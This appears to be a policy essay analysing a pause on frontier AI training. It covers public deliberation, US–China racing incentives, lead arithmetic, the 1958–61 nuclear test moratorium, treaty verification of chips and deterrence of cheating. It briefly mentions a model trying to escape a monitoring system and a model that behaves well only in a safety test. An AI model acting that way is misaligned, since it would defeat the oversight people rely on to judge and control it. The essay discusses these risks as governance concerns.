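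The smaller these groups are, the less reliably their votes indicate national opinion. A simple random sample of 202 people has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and a sample of 40 has one of about 15. If an assembly of 40 voted 22 to 18 to end a moratorium, the result would not show that most of the country agreed. The assembly's reasons would be more useful than the vote count, especially if members explained what would change their minds.

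Learning about a technology can also raise or lower support for it. In an earlier deliberative poll on the use of AI in refugee placement, welfare-to-work programmes and parole, which had a control group, participants became more supportive as they learned more, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. In Britain, people who were more involved were more hostile to GM crops, although the most involved may have been hostile from the start. Neither AI companies nor their critics can safely assume that a better-informed public would take their side.

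Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that people who believe in public deliberation must still decide which questions an assembly should answer. A sensible division would have specialists establish whether a monitoring system catches a model that tries to escape. Citizens could decide how much remaining risk is worth taking for earlier medical advances, and who should bear it. They would still depend on the specialists' estimates, so the choice of witnesses would matter a great deal. In Cambridge, the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument. AI companies could spend much more on preparing their case, so the organisers would have to give the companies' critics money and staff to prepare.

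### Whether there is enough time

AI also changes quickly, so a slow consultation could end with citizens judging models that developers have already replaced. A moratorium reduces this problem because the largest models stop improving while people deliberate, at least if the halt also covers later training.

Deliberation itself need not take long. The Cambridge board's 100 hours would fit into two and a half working weeks, but the board took months, largely because members met only twice a week. A full-time panel could finish within the 60 to 90 days of Amodei's proposed waiting period if somebody had recruited the members and prepared the briefings beforehand. A standing panel would be even faster, but its members might gradually become insiders, so they would need fixed terms.

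Research will probably take longer than consultation. The British trials took several growing seasons, and the Swiss programme reported more than six years after the vote. In a six-month pause, researchers might have four months to produce results and a panel two months to consider them. This would at least avoid the British mistake of consulting people before the findings arrived. The government would need to decide in advance whether to extend the pause or consult without the results if they were late.

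### People outside the electorate

A catastrophe caused by an American model could kill people everywhere, but only US citizens could vote in a US referendum, and the US has about 4% of the world's population. A local decision can also move the work elsewhere. During the Cambridge vote, councillor Barbara Ackerman warned that scientists shut out of their laboratories would work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

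In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026), a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a global citizens' assembly that would give everyone affected some representation and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Each hunter would rather share the stag, but will chase a hare alone if they expect someone else to leave. Similarly, companies and countries might prefer a shared slowdown but still race because they don't trust each other to keep to it. Landemore and Tang think that evaluators chosen by the companies cannot provide that trust, and that it also requires a witness every side finds credible.

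No existing exercise comes close to such an assembly. The Collective Intelligence Project gathered views from 1,103 people in 69 countries, an average of 16 per country, and warns that the sample is not representative. The campaign behind Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI* wants to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance, but so far it has mainly published recommendations and begun designing community assemblies.

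A global assembly would also have no power to stop a training run. Its members could call for a moratorium, but governments could ignore them, as they can any advisory panel. The essay's answer depends on rivals wanting the shared slowdown more than they want to win. Trump opposes a slowdown, and nearly half of his voters in the Politico poll wanted the United States to keep up with other countries even at some risk. A government that takes this view would keep racing even if it fully trusted its rivals to stop.

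## Rivals who do not stop

Trust is enough for a joint pause only if each side would rather pause together than win. Suppose two countries each choose whether to pause or race, and one of their governments scores the four possible results, giving higher scores to the results it prefers.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 4 | 1 |
| This country races | 3 | 2 |

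If the government thinks the rival will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 4q + (1 − q) and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so pausing is better when q exceeds one half. But if pausing alone would be a disaster, scored at −4 instead of 1, q has to exceed 6/7, or about 86%. Two governments could both want the pause and still race because neither is that confident the other will pause.

Now suppose pausing alone scores 1 again, but the government gives 5 to racing while the rival pauses, because it values victory more than a joint pause. Racing then scores higher than pausing whatever the rival does. To get a pause, someone would have to penalise racing or persuade the government that victory is worth less than it believes. Safety research could help persuade it, since a country gains nothing by rushing to superintelligence and losing control of it.

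### How much lead a pause uses up

How badly a country or company suffers from pausing alone depends largely on how far ahead it is:

remaining lead = L − rP

If a leader pauses for P months while a rival continues, its lead shrinks from L months to L − rP months, where r is the rival's speed as a fraction of the leader's normal pace. A leader 8 months ahead that pauses for 6 keeps a lead of 2 months if the rival moves at the leader's normal pace (r = 1), and 5 months if it moves at half that pace (r = 0.5). The lead runs out after a pause of L/r months.

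Amodei estimated in November that the leading US companies were a few months apart and that US models were six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best models by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old, and many of the strongest open models now come from China, so the gap may be closer to Amodei's six to twelve months. In the table, "a few months" means three.

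| Leader and rival | Lead now | After a six-month pause, r = 1 | After a six-month pause, r = 0.5 | Longest pause before the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One US company over another, or closed models over open ones | 3 months | 3 months behind | level | 3 to 6 months |
| US over Chinese models, low estimate | 6 months | level | 3 months ahead | 6 to 12 months |
| US over Chinese models, high estimate | 12 months | 6 months ahead | 9 months ahead | 12 to 24 months |

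A US company that stops alone would therefore probably lose its place to a US rival such as Google well before a Chinese company caught up. A law that stopped every US developer would also stop that company's closest rivals, leaving only Chinese companies, which are further behind. This is a strong reason to prefer a national pause to a pause by one company, even for people who worry mainly about China.

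The formula also covers slowing down. If the leader continues at a fraction s of its normal pace, the remaining lead is L − (r − s)P. A year at half speed shortens the US lead by six months if China continues at the normal US pace, as much as a complete six-month stop would. If Chinese developers are also moving at half the normal US pace, the lead does not shrink.

These estimates are rough because they mostly compare released models, and developers may have stronger ones that they use only internally. If AI systems take over AI research, a three-month lead could also come to mean a large gap in ability, and giving it up would be a bigger sacrifice than it is today.

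### Whether a follower slows down too

A follower can copy, which takes fewer resources than inventing. It can read papers, hire staff from the leader, or learn that an approach works and skip the failures that came before it. It can also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Fudan University, a White House memorandum accused foreign actors, mostly based in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil US models. The White House is an interested party, but if the accusation is accurate, Chinese developers get part of their speed from the companies they are chasing, and would lose some of it if those companies stopped producing better models.

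The essay *America First* uses this kind of doubt to ask whether the United States could slow down alone. It points out that the argument for needing a global agreement assumes China would otherwise overtake it. People who believe that Chinese progress depends heavily on copying should be less worried about this.

A follower can still learn from the leader's existing models during a pause, though, until it has matched them. It may therefore catch up quickly and then find it hard to overtake the leader. Suppose the leader is 8 months ahead and pauses for a year. The follower moves at r = 1 for six months, then slows to r = 0.25 as it runs out of things to copy. The leader ends the pause 8 − 6 − 1.5 = 0.5 months ahead. If r had stayed at 1, the leader would have ended it 4 months behind.

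How soon the follower slows also depends on what the leader releases. Outsiders cannot distil a model that has never been released, so a company that stops releasing models could protect its lead during a pause.

A pause could also make the follower faster. Researchers with nothing to train might move to a developer that is still working, and a government that sees a chance to overtake might spend more. China's chip supply limits how much it could do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China's own chip industry was probably many years behind, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He also said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy, as they tried to build up their own supply. This suggests that r is below 1 for now and that Beijing is working to raise it.

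### Slow down, or stop and negotiate

Amodei would slow down only as far as the lead allows, because he does not want Beijing to overtake the US and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation. These measures are meant to lower r in the formula, so that US companies can slow down without being overtaken. In his September essay, Amodei also wanted democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

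Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks this plan allows far too little time for safety work. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the US lead over China allows. If he is right that it would take many years, the arithmetic supports him. A five-year halt would require a lead of 30 months even if China moved at only half the normal US pace. If one more year of safety work would be enough, the lead might just cover it. The disagreement about China therefore depends largely on how hard it is to make AI safe.

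Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing. This partly answers the claim that a pause is infeasible, because he isn't asking the United States to stop for years while China continues. It leaves open how long Washington should wait before concluding that the talks have failed, though with a six-month lead it could not wait long.

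Senator Sanders wants an immediate halt for a simpler reason. He told reporters that when you are racing towards a cliff, you "hit the brakes", according to Common Dreams. The comparison fits if everyone in the race would suffer the same catastrophe. Arizona Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote in November that a pause on advanced AI "can't wait until 2027", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither remark covers what happens if China continues. Supporters of a pause regardless of China can reply that a catastrophe caused by a US model would be just as bad as one caused by a Chinese model, and that a pause removes at least the first danger while it lasts.

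People also disagree about whether stopping first would make others more willing to follow. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a story on LessWrong, imagines Anthropic pausing and the world responding well. A commenter found this unconvincing because the company in the story offers no evidence for its decision, and he would have thought a real pause without evidence irrational. He also suspected that China mostly does not believe in existential risk from AI and mainly wants relief from US export controls. A company or country that gives up something valuable by pausing does show that it means what it says, but a rival may accept that it is sincere and still think its beliefs are wrong.

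### What Washington and Beijing have said

President Trump rejected the September calls for a slowdown because he wanted to keep the US lead. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A government with this attitude rates victory a 5.

China's foreign ministry also dismissed the appeals for a slowdown, calling them "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", after Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused the campaign of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The complaint was partly justified, since Amodei's plan includes barriers, such as chip controls, intended to keep China behind. Those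 controls might let the US slow down without losing its lead, but they also make Beijing suspicious of a US slowdown.

China's official position favours international rules. In July, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be a "solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi also promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries with their AI capabilities. These proposals are meant to spread the technology, and a country can support them without wanting anyone to slow down.

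Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day. The two statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, and neither mentions a limit on development. The American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI".

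Bessent added on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help with a later moratorium, because two governments that use the same tests would more easily agree on when a model is too dangerous to build.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. By the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should always keep AI under human control. Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but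 offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details about their content or timing.

The talks produced only one specific commitment, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and it would not limit how fast a country trains models. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) traces the commitment to a television interview with Bessent, and VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks.

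New US restrictions aimed at Chinese companies that use advanced American chips in data centres in other countries took effect on the day of the meeting. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She thinks Beijing sees an internal fight in Washington and does not know whom to talk to. Another meeting is expected in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

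At home, the White House relies on a voluntary accord with six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In early December it announced deadlines for them. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that they must appoint an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December and convene an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. The accord may improve the companies' internal controls, but none of the reported deadlines would slow a training run.

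Trump's talk of guardrails is a change from September. If the two governments exchanged test methods and incident reports, they would be better prepared for a joint pause, but there is no public evidence yet that either wants one.

### What China would get from a deal

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is a detailed scenario of how the United States and China could slow down together. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040, whereas companies would have built it in 2030 without a slowdown. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate frontier development, so each can take its time without fearing that the other is cutting corners.

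In the scenario described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027, which helps a little but does not end the race. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates debate several plans. Under Plan D, the country races at full speed. Under Plan B, it slows down as far as it can without losing to China and tries to slow China as well. Plan A depends on a deal that opens AI research to far more outside scrutiny, so that each country can see what the other is doing. The scenario assumes that the United States makes only good choices, while other countries follow their own incentives and sometimes try to thwart it. It therefore shows what a determined US government might achieve, but gives little guidance on how likely such a government is.

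Dave Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that sharing a danger does not settle who stays ahead. Plan A makes the deal attractive to China by giving it access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman thinks these concessions would probably make the deal unacceptable in Washington, while a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look like containment to Beijing.

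The lead formula shows the same difficulty. If both countries fully observe a joint pause, r is zero and the lead stays at L for as long as the pause lasts. This preserves the ranking, which benefits the country in front. The leader could compensate the follower with access to existing models or trade concessions instead of algorithms. It is unknown whether China would accept such an offer, and the chip restrictions of November moved policy away from such concessions.

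Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that he partly regretted writing Plan A as a scenario in which almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, both because voters want it whatever China does and because a government that has already restrained its own companies is more likely to get a deal. People who distrust China usually argue the reverse, that the United States should not regulate until China has agreed to do the same.

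### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The nuclear powers once stopped testing weapons, a central part of their arms race, without a treaty. By the late 1950s, fallout from atmospheric tests had alarmed people around the world. On 31 March 1958, just after completing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the other powers to do the same. The United States and Britain went ahead with their own planned tests, and the Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September.

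Meanwhile, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded in August that a network of roughly 170 monitoring posts on land could detect most violations of a ban. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to suspend US tests for one year from the start of treaty negotiations on 31 October, if the Soviet Union did not test either. Britain made a similar offer. All three countries hurried through their remaining tests, and the Soviet Union held two more on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had begun. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its promise, but that it would hold off anyway. None of the three is known to have held another full nuclear test for almost 34 months.

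The nuclear testing moratorium was a set of separate promises, each with its own conditions. Eisenhower's promise expired on 31 December 1959. He declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union had promised not to test unless a Western power did. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and had tested three more by April 1961. The Soviet government protested but did not resume testing immediately.

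The moratorium probably lasted so long because it required little sacrifice and its most important violations would have been obvious. Weapons laboratories had plenty of data to study from the tests they had rushed through in 1958. They could also keep designing and producing bombs, and the US stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters debris that aircraft can collect far away, so each side could check that the other had stopped the largest tests. Small underground explosions were much harder to detect, and some US officials suspected the Soviet Union of carrying them out. Both governments also wanted to avoid blame for bringing back fallout.

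The restraint ended when relations worsened. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed. In the summer of 1961 the two sides were in a crisis over Berlin. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told his weapons scientists in July that tests would resume, despite objections from the physicist Andrei Sakharov. The government announced the decision at the end of August and tested on 1 September. Within about two months it had set off more than 50 nuclear explosions, including the largest ever, at around 50 megatons.

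The United States resumed underground nuclear tests on 15 September 1961 but took until 25 April 1962 to begin a new series in the atmosphere. The moratorium had harmed the United States mainly because its readiness to test declined while the Soviet Union prepared in secret. In March 1962, President Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

The episode still contributed to the treaty of 1963. The Geneva negotiations had established which kinds of test each country could detect with its own instruments, and that the real disagreement was over inspections for underground tests. The United States wanted about seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments, and in June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as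 long as others did not. Negotiators in Moscow then finished the treaty in less than two weeks. No one can say how much the moratorium contributed to this speed and how much the crisis did, but the negotiators could hardly have finished so quickly without the earlier work.

This history gives some support to Kokotajlo's argument that a country can go first. Separate, conditional promises stopped the tests before anyone had agreed on a treaty, and the moratorium survived two late Soviet tests because Eisenhower chose not to retaliate. The history is less encouraging about what a country would lose by going first, because the weapons laboratories, like the biologists of 1974, had no customers to lose. A country that resumes training may also gain much more than the Soviet Union did from its 1961 tests, which gave it no decisive advantage.

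The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned the nuclear tests that each side could detect from outside. It prohibited explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal, and the United States tested underground until 1992. An AI training run is harder to detect, because it produces no fallout and from a distance looks much like any other work in a data centre.

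## Checking that everyone has stopped

A government that wants to know whether a rival has stopped must find out where the rival's advanced chips are and how they are being used. It must also find out whether researchers are still improving the methods that would let a secret project succeed with fewer chips.

The draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP includes a detailed plan for verifying compliance. Scher and colleagues wrote it in November 2025 for a halt that could last decades, so the plan requires much more checking than a six-month pause would need.

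### Finding the chips

The draft counts chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Any group of linked chips totaling more than 16 units would have to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

The limit of 16 chips is based on how long a forbidden training run would take. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 useful operations per second. Sixteen of them would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft starts requiring approval, and two years to reach the ban at 10^24. Larger groups of chips would reach these thresholds much faster, so the plan starts with them.

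| Linked H100-equivalents | Time to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registering such groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | first day |
| 10,000 | about 1 day | first day |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 2 years |

Owners would have to declare their chips, and officials would compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres, and visit suspicious sites. The largest sites are hard to hide because they need heavy power lines and give off a lot of heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 units. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The treaty text nevertheless gives countries 120 days to register every covered group, which is hard to reconcile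 with an appendix that allows two years for the smallest.

New chips are easier to follow than old ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print them. Monitors could track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. But the register would start with a large gap, because Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

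### Seeing what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can install cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. The operator declares what each group of chips has been calculating, and inspectors rerun a sample of the calculations to see whether they get the same results. Inspectors can also restrict what the chips can do. Training requires much faster connections between chips than serving customers does, so slow cables would let a company run its existing models but not train large new ones. If inspectors still could not tell what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

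Before a permitted training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would hand over its training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. They would check that the code used only methods from an approved list. Monitors could later ask for copies of the partly trained model.

Much of the equipment already exists. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals. But no chip can yet securely report on its own use. A 2024 study from the Center for a New American Security estimated that engineers would need two to five years to develop one that could withstand a capable government. Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress a year later, and they expect fitting the technology to existing chips could take another year or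 two. Until then, inspectors need physical access to the chips, so the draft calls for gathering them in a limited number of places.

Detecting a new training run is much easier than finding out what an existing model is working on. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues could treat monitoring existing models as less urgent, because models did not yet seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. A year later, OpenAI's researchers already relied heavily on AI agents. If a pause let companies keep running their models, they could still use them for AI research, and the power use would look much like that of serving customers.

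### Research and the people who do it

The draft restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways of spreading training across many small sites, and on faster chips. A research division would decide which projects could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but argue that a limit on compute fails without them. They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two thirds every year.

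Inspectors would have to watch people as well as machines. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps only a few hundred are essential to building frontier models. Officials could interview these researchers and watch for several leaving their jobs at once. This would probably expose a large secret project, but Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

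Embedded evaluators could see things that no outside instrument can detect, such as an order to begin a training run. Progress in embedding them has been limited since September. Evaluators have started work at Anthropic but, according to thezvi, without the full access the company promised. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's systems showed that outsiders can find problems a company has missed. However, the reviewers had not confirmed that the problems were fixed, and such confirmation is the most important need for a moratorium.

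An international pause would also need evaluators the other side trusts. Chinese officials have little reason to believe an evaluator that an American company let in voluntarily. The draft treaty would therefore place auditors from both governments in selected organisations, including former AI developers. Companies and governments would worry about espionage, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the treaty's drawbacks.

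Whistleblowers matter most where inspectors cannot go, for example at a military laboratory. The draft would cancel any contract that forbids them to report violations, let them report anonymously, and offer them and their families asylum. The EU's AI Act already extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. That helps an employee of a private company in Europe far more than someone in a secret state project, who would first have to get out of the country.

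### Who decides that someone has cheated

A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would keep the register, coordinate inspections and supervise training runs. In an emergency, its director could immediately change the thresholds for up to 30 days. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee the agency.

If a whistleblower or an intelligence service reported a hidden site, the council could order an inspection, and the country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. A country might have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. But the council decides by consensus, so either of its founding members could block an inspection of its own territory. It could apparently also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Refusing an inspection would look suspicious, but it wouldn't reveal what was in the building. Partly for this reason, the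 United States and China would each keep their own intelligence effort.

The council could respond to a violation by demanding more monitoring, requiring the country to give up chips or calling for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The others would promise not to treat a measured attack of this kind as a provocation. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Such an attack between the United States and China could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

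### How long a violator needs to catch up

A less dangerous response is to resume development, but this works only if the cheating is discovered before the violator has pulled ahead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much time that leaves. In the main scenario, a follower is six months behind a leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because most of the follower's early progress comes from copying, which slows as the gap closes.

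If everything else stays constant, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

where G is the gap, δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and a is what the follower's own research adds each month. Suppose the gap is worth 6 months of progress, copying closes 13.3% of it each month, and the follower's own research adds 0.2. At first the follower gains 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 month of progress per month, which is the leader's usual pace. T is ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months.

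If both countries pause and keep their promises, the gap stays at 6, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so the follower's own research could go twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. If the follower began to cheat then, a would be 0.4 or 0.8, and the formula gives a catch-up time of 8.2 or 5.2 months. Gan's full model, in which research also accelerates as models improve, gives 8.6 or 5.7 months.

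Over two years, the leader therefore loses about half of its time to react, although its lead looks the same. The violation must be detected and the leader must restart before the violator catches up. Inspectors who needed ten months to find a secret project would be fast enough on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later.

### What the countries would pay for

Inspectors can deter violators without being certain to catch them. Gan gives each government a score of 2.5 for a joint pause, 3.2 for cheating successfully, 1 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances. A violator caught in time ends up in an open race. If the chance of being caught in time is p, cheating has an expected score of p + 3.2(1 − p), which is lower than the 2.5 for a joint pause when p is above about 32%.

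As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep the same 32% chance.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Average time in which inspectors must find a secret project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither government would pay more than that for monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, 1.5 buys a system that takes 18 months on average to find a secret project. Adequate monitoring becomes too expensive after month 18.9 of a planned three-year pause.

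By the same figures, a pause with a firm end after 24 months would avoid this problem. Both countries would still be willing to pay for the monitoring until about month 16 or 17, and after that a violator would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. The problem arises in pauses longer than about 26 months. Governments could also address its cause by limiting the number of new chips, which the draft treaty lets the Executive Council do.

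With a 32% chance of discovery, about two out of three attempts to cheat would still succeed. That is little protection if one success could be disastrous. To keep the chance of success below 10%, inspectors would have to find a secret project in about five months on average from the first day, more than three times as fast as either government would pay for.

### How much depends on the assumptions

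The scores are invented, and Gan says the values behind them are not based on evidence. Changing one assumption at a time greatly shifts the date when monitoring becomes too expensive.

| Change to the main scenario | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, after which the scheduled restart comes first |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never holds |
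| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and does not copy | never holds |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |

The scores also assume less danger than the rest of the model. When Gan uses the model's own estimates, in which a race at the start carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so the follower has no reason to fear being caught. After about six months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough to make the leader's threat to restart believable. Under these estimates, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

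Another assumption is that catching up with the paused leader counts as winning. In the main scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day of a three-year pause would overtake the leader's paused models, but the leader would still be the first to reach AI that outperforms the best human experts. A government that cared only about finishing first would therefore have little reason to cheat. For this reason, the exact dates deserve little confidence. The general mechanism is more robust, because a country that adds chips during a pause will need less time to break out of it.

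### Pausing together or alone

Gan also compares the risk of catastrophe when both countries pause with the risk when only the leader does. The table assumes that the paused companies continue their safety research. In the first column, the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the most advanced AI in the model, perhaps because it can then protect the rest of the world. In the second, each country remains dangerous until it reaches that level itself. The third keeps the first column's more optimistic assumption, but AI takes 36 months to reach that level at full speed instead of 18.

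| | Danger ends with the first arrival | Danger continues in the other country | Slower AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% | 87% |
| Leader pauses alone for about 12 months | 29% | 94% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% | 26% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2% | not given | 10% |

Under the optimistic assumption, a leader that pauses alone gets most of the benefit but uses up its lead and cannot continue the pause. A joint pause can last longer because neither side gains on the other. But in the second column, a leader's pause does little about a dangerous model in another country, and even two years of joint restraint leave a 79% risk, partly because the follower's safety research is only half as productive. If the follower did as much safety research as the leader, the leader's pause alone would leave a 62% risk instead of 94%.

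Milder restraint by one country can increase the worldwide risk. A rule that makes developers use older models for AI research slightly lowers the risk from the leader's own models, but with a rival racing, it raises the worldwide risk from 80% to 87%. A limit on monthly danger raises it to 97%. Both rules slow the leader late, when models are already dangerous, and let the follower get close at that stage. Amodei's waiting period also makes developers rely on older models, but only for two or three months, so any such effect would probably be smaller.

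### Whether the checks have to come first

President Kennedy concluded from the nuclear test moratorium that the United States should never again accept one without inspections. The case for applying his rule to AI is that a country that stops without checks may lose its lead before it discovers that its rival continued. Scher and colleagues expect the US and Chinese governments each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so voluntary declarations would not reassure them.

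The checks for a short halt, however, can be much less complete. The number of chips a violator needs depends on the size of the forbidden run and how long the violator has to finish it. The following figures use the same 10^15 operations per second as before.

| Limit on a training run | H100-equivalents needed to exceed it within six months | Within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 6,300 | 1,600 |
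| 10^25 FLOP | 630 | 160 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 63 | 16 |

A six-month halt on runs above 10^26 FLOP would mainly require governments to watch sites with several thousand chips or more. That is slightly below the size that intelligence services can probably find today, and a run ten times as large would need 63,000 chips. A two-year halt at 10^24 FLOP would require them to find groups of 16 chips, which nobody can do reliably. Gan's figures also suggest that shorter pauses are easier to enforce, because a violator needs the most time to catch up at the start of a pause, so less monitoring is enough to deter one then.

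Waiting for complete verification gives chips time to spread, and gives governments that come to see AI as a strategic weapon time to build secret data centres. But Scher and colleagues warn that introducing checks in stages gives countries more opportunities to hide chips. Registration of the largest sites should therefore begin on the first day of a halt, even if secure chips are years away.

Kennedy's rule seems right for a long halt, or one that covers later training and research, because existing checks would miss too much. It is too strict for a six-month halt on the largest pretraining runs. A national halt of that kind is easier still to check, since a government can demand its own companies' records and question their staff. Washington would have to rely on intelligence to know what China was doing, as it already does.

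## How a moratorium ends

Inspectors can deter cheating with fairly rough methods if the moratorium is short. Whether it stays short depends on who may end it and on what happens by default if they make no decision. The default deserves as much attention as the decision, because officials miss deadlines and opponents block votes.

| Exit | Who decides | If nobody decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
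| Fixed date | Legislators, when they write the law | Development resumes | The date passes with the work undone |
| Safety test | Testers, or whoever interprets their results | The halt continues | No developer can pass, or a model behaves well only in the test |
| Completed research programme | The body that accepts the final report | The halt continues | The report is years late, or development resumes whatever it found |
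| Vote | A parliament, the voters or the members of a treaty | Depends on the wording | A minority gets its way by blocking the vote |
| Opening of a regulator | The government that staffs it | The halt continues | The office opens before anyone knows how to judge a model |
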